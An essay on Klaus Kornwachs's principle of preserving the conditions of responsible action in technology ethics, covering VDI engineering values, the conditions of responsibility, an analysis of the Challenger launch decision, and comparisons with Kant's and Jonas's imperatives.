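# Klaus Kornwachs's principle of preserving the conditions of responsible action

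## Kornwachs and the problem of conflicting values in engineering

The German philosopher Klaus Kornwachs proposed the principle of preserving conditions (*Prinzip der Bedingungserhaltung*) as a rule in the ethics of technology for cases in which the people who design, sell, use or live beside a technology disagree about what matters most. Roughly, following the principle means leaving everyone involved able to act responsibly. Kornwachs regards it as a general ethical rule and applies it to engineers in particular, who often have to serve several values at once and cannot serve all of them fully.

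Kornwachs came to ethics from physics. He wrote his diploma thesis on molecular spectroscopy and took a doctorate in the analytic philosophy of language in 1976. According to *Klaus Kornwachs*, a profile on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, he worked at two Fraunhofer institutes for applied research in Stuttgart from 1979 to 1992, eventually heading a department whose work included technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences. He held the chair of philosophy of technology at the Brandenburg Technical University in Cottbus from September 1992 to April 2011. He stated the principle in a 1994 essay on the philosophy and ethical practice of technology assessment, and published a book named after it in 2000. His paper *Ethics and Engineering* (2004), developed from a seminar talk in Budapest in May 2001, gives an account of the principle in English.

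### Why responsibility became the central term

For a long time philosophers paid little attention to technology, and those who did, such as Marx and Heidegger, mostly wrote about "technology" as a single force. Grunwald (2013) points out in *Handbuch Technikethik* that this level of abstraction did not allow them to judge particular technologies. The atomic bomb brought the responsibility of scientists into public debate, and in the 1970s engineers began to discuss a professional oath modeled on the one physicians take. Grunwald dates the philosophical breakthrough to 1979, when Hans Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* and demanded that the effects of human action remain compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth.

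According to Grunwald, responsibility caught on over other ethical terms partly because technology lets people decide things they once had to accept as nature or fate, and many of these decisions have no settled custom to guide them. At the same time, from the 1960s on, the unintended effects of technology became hard to overlook, first with dirty air and water and later with the ozone hole and the accidents at Bhopal and Chernobyl. People are responsible for more when they can do more and know that their actions may cause harm far away.

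Many engineers resisted the conclusion. They held that a device is morally neutral and that only its user does good or evil with it, a view that Grunwald finds widespread into the 1990s. Kornwachs thinks new technology has made this untenable. His plainest example is the nuclear weapon, which nobody can treat as neutral and leave to the user's discretion. He also has a more theoretical reason for preferring an ethics of responsibility, which is supposed to avoid the failures of two older approaches. People who judge actions only by their consequences cannot rule out violations of human rights, while those who judge only by principles ignore side effects, as in crusades and wars for liberty.

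Professional associations began responding with codes of conduct in the 1980s. Kornwachs found these codes unsystematic and thought they reflected rather too much suspicion of immoral interests everywhere. He wanted a foundation for arguing for a code, which led him to ask what an ethical theory consists of.

### The layers of an ethical theory

Kornwachs answers with a layered diagram. Principles are at the top. These are very general rules for judging actions, such as the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness, the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative. Next to them are values, which are aims ranked by priority. A thinker uses the principles and ranked values to derive norms, which are statements that something is obligatory, allowed or forbidden. For example, "you should not kill" is the norm that goes with the value of life. Norms are still general, so people need what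 Kant called the power of judgment to derive rules for particular kinds of action. Actions and their effects are below the rules, and reward and punishment are at the bottom. Kornwachs writes that a moral code is ineffective without institutions that can impose sanctions.

A hypothetical case shows how the layers connect. An engineer who designs boilers accepts the Golden Rule and ranks safety above economy. She derives the norm that nobody may expose operators to a preventable explosion, and from that norm she derives the rule that every boiler must have a second relief valve. Inspectors can shut down a plant that lacks one. If she ranked economy above safety and everything else stayed the same, the norm would require preventing explosions only where prevention pays, and the second valve would become optional.

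Kornwachs describes this as "plugging in" different principles and values to see which norms come out. Two people can use the exercise to find where they disagree. It also explains why philosophers keep arguing about principles while most people agree on most everyday norms. Different principles, combined with different values, can lead to the same norm.

The diagram looks like a logical system in which principles are the axioms and moral judgments the theorems. Kornwachs, who is interested in logic, likes the comparison but says it fails because no principle in the diagram yields the order of priority among the values, so somebody has to set it. He adds that the arrows from top to bottom suit teaching better than practice, where a person starts from a concrete situation with a few options and works upward. The two directions, he says, need not lead to the same result.

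### Shared values, different rankings

This gap in the deduction matters because, according to Kornwachs, people rank values differently. He sees wide agreement on basic values across nearly all cultures and religions, but differences in how they prioritize them. For example, a journalist and a politician both believe in truth, but the journalist will give it more weight when values conflict. For religions, he relies on the theologian Hans Küng, whose studies suggest that they hold broadly comparable values but rank them differently.

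One person can even have several rankings of values, one for each role. Kornwachs illustrates this with the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, when engineers warned of a technical fault and a manager responded by advising one of them to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Kornwachs, relying on a magazine report, writes that a NASA manager said this to the engineer Roger Boisjoly. In the usual account, a senior manager at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the boosters, said it to Robert Lund, the firm's head of engineering. To change his mind, the man only had to rank a value he already held more highly.

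Kornwachs takes his values for engineering from guideline 3780 of the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the Association of German Engineers. The VDI first issued the guideline in 1991. The English names of the values in the table below come from the bilingual edition, VDI's *Technikbewertung* (2000). The examples in the last column come from Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, a handout for teachers in the state of Baden-Württemberg.

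| Value | German name | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Funktionsfähigkeit | feasibility, reliability, service life, technical efficiency |
| Economy | Wirtschaftlichkeit | low costs, profit, survival and growth of the firm |
| Prosperity | Wohlstand | growth, full employment, fair distribution |
| Safety | Sicherheit | bodily integrity, survival of individuals and of humanity, low risk |
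| Health | Gesundheit | physical and mental well-being, longer life |
| Environmental quality | Umweltqualität | protection of species and landscapes, thrifty use of resources |
| Personality development | Persönlichkeitsentfaltung | freedom of action, privacy, creativity |
| Societal quality | Gesellschaftsqualität | participation, solidarity, order, justice |

Kornwachs stresses that the VDI offered the list as a proposal and left the priorities open, and he gives the eight values in alphabetical order so as not to suggest a ranking. He thinks an assessment that omits any of them is incomplete, while adding values does no harm. Kornwachs (2021), in *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?*, reports that the few attempts to shorten the list had little success. He also recalls that his book of 2000 proposed a ninth value, error-friendliness, the property of a system in which a malfunction does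 only small damage. A ninth value makes the list more complete but adds another item to rank, and eight values already allow 40,320 orders of priority, not counting ties.

The most familiar conflict is between safety and cost. Kornwachs draws a field with economy along one side and safety along the other, and says that engineers must decide for themselves where in this field the line of an attractive solution runs. In an invented example, a reinforced door frame adds 200 euros to the price of a car and saves one life for every 100,000 cars sold, which comes to 20 million euros per life. Two engineers can accept these figures and agree that safety and economy both matter, yet one will fit the frame while the other spends the money elsewhere or not at all. More data will not settle their disagreement, and neither will the guideline, because its eight values come without a rule of precedence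 or a philosophical argument for preferring any of them, as Lehrerfortbildung BW warns teachers.

Kornwachs gives little evidence for the claim that people share their values, and people who agree on a word can disagree about its content. The table puts bodily integrity and low risk together under "safety", but a person who cares about the first may reject a gamble that looks fine to someone who cares about the second. Kornwachs himself weakens the claim later in the 2004 paper, where he writes that some things count as values in one culture, company or religion but not in another, and that a person's values shift between the teenage years and adulthood. It is safer to assume the stronger disagreement, called value pluralism, in which people hold several basic values and rank them differently, and no single value is the source of the rest. Kornwachs does not regard this as a misfortune. Anyone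 who respects freedom of conscience must expect free people to rank values differently, and he considers conflict a normal part of an ethics.

An individual can resolve a conflict of values by deciding how to rank them. An engineer who has ranked safety and economy knows what to do about the door frame. In a moral dilemma she does not, because she finds every available option morally unacceptable, however she ranks her values. Kornwachs sketches a dilemma from the German debate about nuclear power. Keeping the reactors risks another Chernobyl, while closing them, some people predicted, would leave the country short of energy and wreck its economy. He admits that the sketch is crude and notes that estimates of both harms depend partly on the interests and fears of whoever makes them. Better estimates may therefore show that some apparent dilemmas are not real ones. Kornwachs doubts that this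 will be true of all of them, and he rejects the hope that rational ethics could remove every conflict.

### Who answers for the result

When a technology does harm, the dispute over values becomes a dispute over who is responsible. Kornwachs takes his definition of responsibility from Roman law, where somebody had to respond to questions before a court. A *subject*, acting by free will and free choice, answers for an *object*, which is what the subject has done and its effects up to some limit. The subject answers to an *instance*, the person or body entitled to ask. Kornwachs's possible instances include a boss, a court, one's children, the nation, history and God. Possible *sanctions* include reward, punishment and the duty to compensate for the damage.

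Responsibility is thus a relation, and it can fail at any of its terms. In a small workshop, all of them are easy to identify. If a blade breaks, the customer complains to the smith who made it, and the smith pays. Modern firms divide the work, and Kornwachs observes that responsibility spreads out with it, which he calls diffusion. Groups and committees make the decisions. No individual develops a car, and "the management" also consists of many people at many levels.

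When a car's brakes fail and the driver dies, each term of the responsibility relation can be hard to apply. The subject is hard to find because one team chose the supplier, another wrote the specification and a committee approved the budget. The object is also unclear, since each team's contribution was harmless alone and the failure arose from the combination. Kornwachs notes that the instance that can punish people is usually different from the one to which they feel they owe an answer. An engineer may feel answerable to the passengers, while only her employer can dismiss her. Sanctions may also fail to apply, because the firm can show that it obeyed every formal rule.

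On who should pay, Kornwachs names the shareholders, the managers, the engineers and also the customers, whose demand for low prices constrained the design, but each can blame the others. He concedes that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory theory of collective responsibility, so one cannot simply treat "the company" as the responsible subject.

People can pass their responsibility to history as well as to a company. Kornwachs (1999) argues in *Fortschritte und andere Schritte*, a revised version of his inaugural lecture at Cottbus, that believers in automatic progress do this. If history moved in the right direction by itself, engineers could be wrong only about technical details. Kornwachs replies that engineers, managers, scientists and consumers take the steps themselves and remain accountable for them. He also says that an ethics for conflicts between norms must come out of conversation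 with the people who develop, use, enjoy and suffer technology and those who set its political conditions, and that no professor can supply it ready-made.

The existing tools for settling conflicts do not meet this demanding condition. Lawyers have rules of precedence, such as the rule that a higher law overrides a lower one, but these work because the parties already accept the same legal order. The philosophers Hans Lenk and Patricia Werhane have offered similar rules for morality. Lenk puts universal moral responsibility above the responsibility attached to a job, so under his rule the man at Thiokol should have kept his engineering hat on. Both he and Werhane put the moral rights of individuals before considerations of utility. Kornwachs discusses these rules with sympathy but raises a difficulty about the first: people who do not share Kant's belief in a universal moral law will want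 to know what "universal moral responsibility" means. The difficulty goes further than he takes it, because putting rights before utility is itself a ranking, and someone who puts utility first has no reason to accept it as a neutral way of settling the dispute.

Open discussion of priorities helps, and Kornwachs expects informed agreement to resolve most conflicts, though not all. For the rest, he looks for norms that people from many moral cultures could accept even though they rank values differently, and that would stay acceptable if someone's values shifted a little.

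## What the principle says and how it is applied

To find such norms, Kornwachs asks what people need in order to act responsibly at all, whatever they value. In the 2004 paper, he tells people to act so "that the condition of the possibilities for responsible behaviour be conserved", and he applies this to "all individuals involved". He gives a shorter German version in a chapter on business ethics in *Zur Zukunft der Bereichsethiken* (ed. Maring, 2016): *Handle so, dass die Bedingungen verantwortlichen Handelns für alle Beteiligten erhalten bleiben* (act so that the conditions of responsible action remain in place for everyone involved). "Behaviour" in the English paper loosely translates *Handeln*, which means action, something a person can give reasons for.

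The principle protects the possibility of responsible action, but it does not require keeping every option open. A town that builds a bridge gives up the chance of a harbor on the same site, but its residents can still sue the builder, vote out the council and decide about the next bridge. If the bridge costs so much that the town can do nothing for forty years except pay off the debt, the residents also lose much of their ability to act on later decisions. Kornwachs's principle gives a reason to object only to this second bridge, whereas a rule to keep every option open would forbid both bridges and almost everything else engineers build.

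*Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), the code of ethics of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), tells engineers to preserve the conditions of self-responsible action. It also tells them to avoid consequences that turn into *Sachzwänge*, or practical constraints, such as the pressure of a crisis or the need to recoup an investment, which leave people able only to react. Kornwachs presents his principle as the basis of a proposed code and refers to the VDI's code. Kitano (2009), in *ドイツにおける技術倫理の特徴* ("Characteristics of Technology Ethics in Germany"), does not mention him and traces the clause to the "provisional morality" of the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who helped write the code. Hubig means a morality for acting under uncertainty, which people expect to revise as they learn more. Since a committee wrote the code, both accounts may be right.

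### The argument from dignity

Kornwachs wrote a 150-page book on the principle, *Das Prinzip der Bedingungserhaltung* (2000), but his justification in English is conditional and only a few sentences long. He argues that if one believes that being able to act responsibly is part of human dignity and a good life, then people should enable one another to act responsibly. They must therefore concede that others are also trying to do so, each by their own moral standards. Kornwachs says that this leads to the principle.

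The first inference needs a premise Kornwachs does not state. If responsible action is part of my dignity, I have a reason to protect my own ability to act responsibly, but I have a reason to protect yours only if I also think your dignity counts as much as mine. Most readers today will supply this premise without noticing, but someone who believes in a natural aristocracy would not.

Kornwachs concludes that the principle requires tolerance of other people's moralities, an inference that an example can help defend. Suppose an engineer lets a colleague decide freely, as long as he uses her ranking of values. He is then carrying out her judgment and can justify the result only by pointing to her. If she wants him to answer for what he does, she has to let him use his own standards. Kornwachs adds that she need not accept her colleague's moral choice, only his right and duty to make one and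 act on it.

Taken alone, that right would protect a fanatic. The limit has to come from the words "for all involved". Someone who destroys other people's conditions of responsible action violates the principle, even if he is acting on his own morality.

### The six conditions

Kornwachs derives the conditions from his definition of responsibility by asking what each of its terms requires. He lists them in one paragraph and mostly leaves readers to work out what would destroy them.

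To act responsibly, a person needs real options to choose from. A manager can remove those options just by setting a deadline. Kitano reports an example from the committee that prepared the VDI code, in which a corporation under competitive pressure sets a development deadline so short that nobody can assess the technology's effects. The person must also be a free and conscious agent. Threats destroy this condition and, on a natural reading, so does deception, because people who do not know about a danger cannot decide whether to accept it.

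There must be a clearly defined object of responsibility. Firms that divide the work too finely destroy this condition, as in the example of the failed brakes. There must also be an instance to answer to. In 2004 Kornwachs still counted history and God among the possible instances, but in his later chapter for Maring he writes that people who name such vague instances are probably trying to conceal who is responsible, since neither history nor God can impose sanctions.

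Sanctions must be possible. A company can prevent them by putting its risky business into a subsidiary with no assets. Finally, the effects of an action should occur within a human timescale. Releasing a poison that does its damage after three centuries violates this condition, because everyone who could have been held responsible will be dead by then.

Preserving the conditions of responsible action includes preserving a person's exposure to punishment. If nobody can call an engineer to account, the people who depend on her have only her word that she acted responsibly, and no way to hold her to it.

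People may have to create some conditions of responsible action before they can preserve them. One such condition is a clear object of responsibility. With a new technology, this may be missing from the start because, as Kornwachs admits, nobody has settled whether engineers are responsible for side effects they could not foresee.

### The pragmatic syllogism

To apply the conditions to engineering, Kornwachs describes how engineers reason. An engineer who wants B and knows that A causes B does A. Kornwachs calls this the pragmatic syllogism and writes the rule she follows as "B per A", meaning that to get B, one does A. Philosophers of action usually reason in the other direction, from what a person did to what the person wanted. For example, if Peter knew that only the train would get him to Amsterdam that night, and he caught the train, they conclude that he must have wanted to go to Amsterdam.

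The rule does not follow from the causal knowledge. Heat hardens clay, but this does not imply that anyone ought to heat clay; someone must also want bricks. The rule can also work without the knowledge, as it did for potters who fired clay for thousands of years before anyone understood the chemistry. Engineers are therefore responsible for their choice of goal as well as their actions, and for the quality of their knowledge or, where they have none, for whether the rule works.

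In reality, A produces B only with some probability and has side effects as well, which Kornwachs calls B′. He classifies them as follows.

| Side effect | Intended | Not intended but foreseeable | Neither intended nor foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | over-engineering, marketing effects | synergies | positive surprise |
| Not wanted | "crime" | slippery slope argument | technology assessment |

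The entries include both effects and ways of dealing with them. A slippery slope argument, for instance, is a reason to postpone a harmless action because it could start a process with an unacceptable end. An effect can be intended by one person and unwanted by another, as when criminals intend effects that their victims do not want. The other entries also depend on whose point of view is taken, since what is a synergy for a manufacturer may be a nuisance to the neighbors.

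Kornwachs then checks each part of the syllogism against the six conditions. His grid has thirty cells, some of which he leaves empty or fills with questions. The table below gives the main results.

| Part | What the conditions require | What remains open or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that A causes B | free research, alternative designs, a duty to know, scrutiny by scientists and engineers | few sanctions beyond technical standards and codes of ethics |
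| Goal B | open discussion of aims; someone who answers for the choice to the market, a boss or conscience | no legal sanctions for choosing a bad goal |
| Action A | no compulsion to do A; an organization to answer to | how to hold a collective responsible |
| Effect B | liability of the producer to everyone involved | whether one can judge a probability morally |
| Side effect B′ | liability of whoever caused it, perhaps to everyone who could be affected | who is responsible for a surprise |

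The requirements are fairly definite for knowledge and goals, which engineers can examine before they act, but much less so for side effects, where people most need to know who is responsible.

### The norms Kornwachs derives

The first norm is a duty to know. Engineers must find out whether their causal knowledge is reliable, or at least whether the rule works, and estimate probabilities where they can. Nobody can put a probability on a surprise, so Kornwachs recommends sketching "development paths" that list what might happen if a technology developed quickly, at normal speed or slowly. He concedes that this does not remove the uncertainty but thinks engineers have a duty to do it anyway. They must also pass on what they know to later generations.

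Another duty is to translate other people's morality into one's own terms. In the example of the reinforced door frame, an engineer who ranks safety first may suspect that a colleague who wants to leave the reinforcement out cares only about money. He might reply that a cheaper car lets more families replace old cars that have no airbags. She can weigh this argument because it is about safety. If he has no such argument, she has at least found out where they differ. Kornwachs expects no more from translation, which he considers a first step in resolving a conflict. The duty is mutual, so the colleague must also try to understand her.

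Under the principle, people should also avoid moral dilemmas in advance, because someone caught in one can hardly act responsibly, and so it is wrong to push others into one. In the chapter for Maring, Kornwachs gives the example of sweets beside a supermarket checkout. Parents waiting in line must either fight with their children in public or buy food they consider unhealthy, and the shop profits from its estimate of how many will give in. Kornwachs considers it immoral to design such a model to gain from other people's dilemmas, though he does not object to ordinary competition. The example is weak because few parents would find a public quarrel with a child morally unacceptable, even if it is embarrassing. If such a mild predicament counts as a dilemma, a large part of marketing is wrong under the principle.

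Kornwachs argues that because most people who face a real dilemma are not heroes, engineers should design technology and organizations to allow "non-heroic" solutions. The drafters of the VDI's 2002 code reasoned similarly. Kitano recounts that they knew of engineers who had lost their jobs after correctly warning about safety defects in BART, the San Francisco Bay Area rail system. Hubig concluded that a code must provide places where engineers can appeal and seek arbitration, so that they need not become lone heroes or victims. The code accordingly tells engineers to seek institutional support first, and to consider alerting the public or refusing further work only in an emergency. Hubig told Kitano in 2009 that such support was still inadequate in Germany.

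Kornwachs also says that engineers who cannot reconcile their values with their employer's should be free to leave without sanctions or damage to their job prospects. This protects the engineer but does little for the people who will use the product after she leaves.

### The Challenger launch

Checking the January 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger against the conditions shows what they can identify. Kornwachs uses the case only to illustrate a conflict of roles, so the following check goes beyond what he wrote.

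The presidential commission under William Rogers established the facts. On the evening of January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. The forecast for the launch site was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to close the gap in time. The worst leak of hot gas so far had occurred on the coldest flight, at a joint temperature of about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and Thiokol recommended against launching below that. But gas had also leaked on a warm flight, and NASA's booster managers sharply challenged the recommendation.

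Thiokol asked for a break. Its engineers repeated their objections, but four managers made the decision. One of them, Robert Lund, changed his mind after his superior's remark about the two hats, and the company recommended the launch. Challenger lifted off the next morning at an air temperature of about 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 degrees Celsius). The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

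In the pragmatic syllogism, A was launching that morning, B was a successful mission, and B′, the side effect, was a leak at a joint. The leak was unintended and foreseeable, since the engineers had foreseen it.

NASA had a real option, because it could wait for warmer weather and had already postponed this launch several times. The time horizon was also well within human scale. The object of responsibility was clear at first, since the question was whether it was safe to launch in this cold. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the question changed during the conference, and that from then on he and his colleagues had to prove a launch would be unsafe. They could not prove this with the data they had.

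The conditions concerning the agent and the instance failed more badly. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. Nobody had told the crew either, so the astronauts, though free and conscious, could not decide whether to accept the danger. The engineers answered to managers who were anxious to satisfy a major customer, and the engineers had no regular way to reach the officials above those on the call.

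Sanctions were possible, but they penalized responsible action. A company that opposed a launch risked annoying its customer. Allan McDonald was the Thiokol manager who had refused to sign the launch recommendation. After he testified about that night, the company demoted him, and it gave him a senior post again only after members of Congress intervened.

This launch was wrong under any sensible safety rule, so the verdict alone gives little support to the principle. Under the principle, the managers were also wrong to take the decision away from people who were entitled to make it, and they would have been wrong even if the shuttle had returned safely. The principle suggests a modest remedy that would have required no heroism from Boisjoly, namely a rule that every objection from an engineer must reach the crew and the final decision-maker.

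### A hidden supreme value

The launch is an easy case because almost everyone involved wanted the crew to survive. The principle is supposed to work where people want different things. Two objections arise in such cases, and neither comes from a published critic.

One objection is that Kornwachs relies on a supreme value without admitting it. He claims that his norms do not depend on a particular value system, yet the statement that everyone should be able to act responsibly seems to express a value that ranks above safety, economy and the rest. In his chapter for Maring, he classes responsibility as a principle of an ethical theory, not as one of its values. On this view, responsibility is a test of how people pursue aims such as safety and economy.

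Moving responsibility to a different part of the theory does not answer the objection. Kornwachs himself says that principles favor particular values, as the principle of the greatest happiness favors welfare. He also writes in the same chapter that some of the conditions of responsible action correspond to fairness, justice and freedom.

A better reply is that people who rank values, whatever those values are, want to act on their ranking, and for this they need options, a clear head and some idea of what they are doing. This gives people a reason to preserve their own conditions of responsible action, but not other people's. For example, the head of a religious order who ranks obedience above personal judgment needs these conditions for himself but has no reason to want them for his novices. If the novices joined freely and may leave, Kornwachs can say that they have kept their conditions.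 If they may not leave, the order violates the principle, but its head can fairly reply that this judgment rests on a value he does not share.

The principle is therefore neutral only between people who already accept that everyone's dignity counts equally. This fits Kornwachs's more cautious statement that the norms should survive "limited changes of value systems", but not his claim at the end of the 2004 paper that they are invariant whatever value system one chooses. The principle is still useful, because two engineers who disagree about door frames will usually agree about equal dignity.

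### Conflicts between one person's conditions and another's

The other objection is that the principle doesn't settle cases where preserving one person's conditions damages someone else's. If a government required every car to have a device that prevents speeding, drivers couldn't speed even to get to a hospital, but fewer pedestrians would die. No policy fully preserves both the drivers' options and the pedestrians' lives.

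A driver with a speed limiter can still act responsibly in almost every respect, but a pedestrian killed by a speeding car can no longer act at all. A reasonable reading of the principle is that, between two losses, people should prefer the one that leaves everyone able to act responsibly. Kornwachs does not state this rule, but it fits his emphasis on the possibility of responsible action and would settle many cases where one loss is much greater than the other.

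The principle would not settle a conflict in which the losses are alike. If a reservoir must flood one of two similar valleys, the residents of either will lose their homes, their work and much of their control over their lives. Kornwachs's best suggestion, from the 2016 chapter, is to treat the people affected as an "instance", meaning a body to which whoever decides must answer. The residents of both valleys would then get a hearing, but they may well still disagree afterwards.

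The VDI's 2002 code supplements the principle with an order of precedence for conflicts of values: human rights come before utility, the public good before private interests, and sufficient safety before functionality and economy. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, Lenk and Maring also propose priority rules for conflicts of responsibility, but say these still need much more work. Such rules can settle cases that the principle does not, but only for people who accept the ranking they are based on.

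In 2002 the VDI put justice to human beings before any rights of nature. The September 2021 edition of its *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* drops this rule and places environmental protection beside human rights, ahead of utility, in an order it describes as universally recognized. The new edition keeps the core of the clause on preserving the conditions of self-responsible action and expressly applies it to conflicts of values. This is some evidence for Kornwachs's hope that people can agree on the conditions even as their priorities change, but it comes from one association in one country.

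## How the principle compares with Kant's and Jonas's imperatives

Kornwachs claims that his principle generalizes Kant's categorical imperative. He also places it beside the imperative of responsibility, which Hans Jonas wrote for an age of powerful technology.

### The claim to generalize Kant

Kant tells people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the rule a person is actually following, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will." In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks what would happen if everyone followed this rule. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow money by making them.

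Kornwachs describes Kant's imperative as a procedure for checking whether one's way of acting could become a law for everybody, and he considers it a generalization of the Golden Rule. He writes that his own principle "has been shown" to generalize Kant's imperative, but the 2004 paper contains no proof. In his chapter for Maring, he says only that ethical principles test whether conduct can be generalized by some standard, such as accepted values. He refers readers to his 2000 book for the problem of justifying such principles.

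A rule that generalizes another should forbid at least everything the other forbids. Kant's imperative and Kornwachs's principle both condemn a false promise to repay a loan, because a lender who believes the lie cannot decide whether to take the risk. But they differ on fare dodging on a half-empty tram. Kant's imperative forbids it because the dodger's maxim could not be a universal law, since a tram company without paying passengers would soon stop running. Kornwachs's principle allows it because one unpaid fare leaves the driver, the company and the other passengers as able to act responsibly as before. The claim that Kornwachs's principle generalizes Kant's imperative is therefore false in this strict sense.

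Kornwachs's principle also rules out some actions that are hard to fault with Kant's test. In the example of the failed brakes, so many teams shared the work that nobody could answer for it. Yet the managers' maxim, "divide the work wherever this saves time," does not defeat itself when everyone follows it. A Kantian would have a better case against the managers under another of Kant's formulas, that people must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means roughly the capacity to use reason to set one's own ends, which is close to what Kornwachs wants to protect.

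Kant's test is better described as presupposing some of Kornwachs's conditions, because people who cannot choose have no maxims to test. Also, no one can consistently will a universal law of destroying other people's ability to choose, because the law would destroy their own ability too. Burckhart (2012) makes a related point about responsibility in general, that people who hold someone responsible assume that this person acted freely and can give reasons, and that at least since Kant they have attributed this freedom to one another as rational beings. But deriving part of Kornwachs's principle from Kant's in this way is the opposite of generalizing Kant's.

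Kornwachs's principle is still more general than Kant's in a looser sense, because it is compatible with more moralities, though it also demands less. Kant believed in a single moral law that everyone can recognize, and he asks whether my maxim could be everyone's law. Kornwachs gives up the idea of a morality valid for all people at all times and asks whether everyone could still act responsibly by their own standards, which may differ from mine.

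The two also disagree about what people need to act well. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a prince who threatens to hang a man unless he gives false testimony against someone honest. Kant writes that the man may not know whether he would refuse, but must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kornwachs does not expect people to be heroes and would focus on the prince, who has put the man in a situation where he can barely act responsibly. Kant also denied that duties can truly conflict, so he did not need a duty to keep people out of moral dilemmas.

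### Jonas's imperative

Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught at the New School in New York, found a different gap in Kant's ethics. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argues that all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed and that human action had a short reach. He illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people who plow the earth and net fish, but still describes the earth as ageless and unwearied. Farmers with mules could not harm the earth as a whole, so morality had to govern only how people treated their contemporaries.

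According to Jonas, modern technology has changed this because people can now damage the whole biosphere and the effects of their actions accumulate. One trawler does little harm, but a fleet that improves its nets for fifty years may leave nothing to catch. Later generations must act in circumstances that nobody has experienced. Jonas adds that such a process may use up what it depends on.

Kant's test does not forbid ending humanity, or gaining happiness for the living through the nonexistence of later generations, because people can imagine either without contradiction. Jonas also notes that Kant's test is a thought experiment in which real consequences do not count. He wants people to consider the actual effects of their actions, which must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Another of his wordings comes very close to Kornwachs's principle: "Do not compromise the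 conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addresses the imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, since individuals seldom act on this scale.

In 1973 Jonas could not yet justify the demand that humanity continue. He wrote that its ultimate grounding had to be metaphysical, but admitted he was stuck because modern science had eroded the foundations from which anyone might derive norms. His 1979 book supplies an argument. An animal seeks food and flees danger, so its own existence matters to it. Jonas concludes that there are purposes in nature, and he holds that a world with purposes is better in itself than a world without any. Young's summary in *Hans Jonas* is that nature has a "volition" toward the evolution of conscious life, that this is the good in itself, and that nobody may therefore put human existence at stake. The argument is weak where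 it moves from striving to value, because a critic can agree that every animal strives to live and still ask why its striving makes the world better.

In the 1979 book, Jonas also argues that when experts disagree about whether a technology could destroy humanity or its essential character, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He compares action under uncertainty to a wager in which people may risk much that is their own but never the whole of humanity. He recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining distant disasters vividly enough to learn what is worth protecting. In 1973, however, he had thought that fear worked only for dangers close enough to hit the people who caused them.

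### What each of them protects, and for whom

Kornwachs comments only briefly on Jonas. In the 2004 paper, he credits Jonas's book with the rise of responsibility as a concept in debates about technology. In a footnote to his chapter for Maring, he names Jonas's principle and his own as two ways of building responsibility into an ethical theory at the level of principles. He does not compare the two principles in either text.

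Kornwachs's principle and Jonas's imperative have more in common than their wording suggests. Jonas describes the survival of humanity as the premise of all obligation, because without people there would be no "candidates for a moral order". In 1979 he called the possibility of responsibility in the world the first thing for which people are responsible. But Kornwachs also wants these candidates to have options, a clear task and someone to answer to. If a government abolished its courts, the number of candidates would stay the same, but many of them would lose a condition of responsible action.

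Jonas and Kornwachs also justify their demands differently. If Jonas is right about the value of being, his imperative binds everyone, including people who care nothing for human dignity. But few people accept his metaphysics, and those who reject it need another reason to obey. Kornwachs starts from a belief in dignity that many people already hold, but he doesn't explain why there should be responsible agents at all.

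Kornwachs's principle sets out a duty to "all individuals involved", so each person's loss counts. Jonas's duty is to humanity as a whole, which people could fulfill while sacrificing many individuals. Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who otherwise shared Jonas's concern, objected that letting the poor starve so that the rest survive would also preserve the species. But Jonas has a clearer answer about people who do not yet exist. Kornwachs asks whether everyone who could be affected in the future counts as an instance, and reports views ranging from no obligation to a duty to inform later generations.

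Kornwachs has trouble with the distant future because he models responsibility on a trial. Jonas knew that this model fails here. He writes that the culprits will be gone by the time the unborn can complain. His own model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who cannot call anyone to account. Hoppe (2024), in *Das „Prinzip Antworten“*, criticizes sociologists who treat responsibility in ecological crises as a matter of attributing deeds to someone, and turns to Jonas for an alternative. Her criticism also applies to Kornwachs's definition, though a theory that doesn't require anyone to demand answers makes it easier for everyone to feel responsible without being held to account.

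### Apel and Hubig on the conditions of action

Apel proposed that people must preserve the conditions of argument. In *Transformation der Philosophie* (1973), he argues that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted certain norms, such as treating the others as equal partners and giving them reasons. Someone who argues that nobody owes anyone reasons is offering reasons while denying the need for them. Apel concludes that people must secure the survival of humanity as the real community of people who communicate, and make it more like an ideal community in which only arguments count. Böhler (2015), in *Hans Jonas und die Aufhebung der klassischen Philosophie*, ranks Apel's philosophy beside Jonas's as one of the main attempts to carry classical philosophy forward by transforming it.

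Kornwachs cites Apel and comes close to this position when he says that free discussion of values, without pressure, is itself a value because rational ethics is impossible without it. Apel's argument could also supply what Kornwachs's derivation lacks, a reason to treat other people as equals that does not depend on already believing in their dignity. But it works only on people who are willing to argue, so the head of a religious order who simply commands his novices does not contradict himself.

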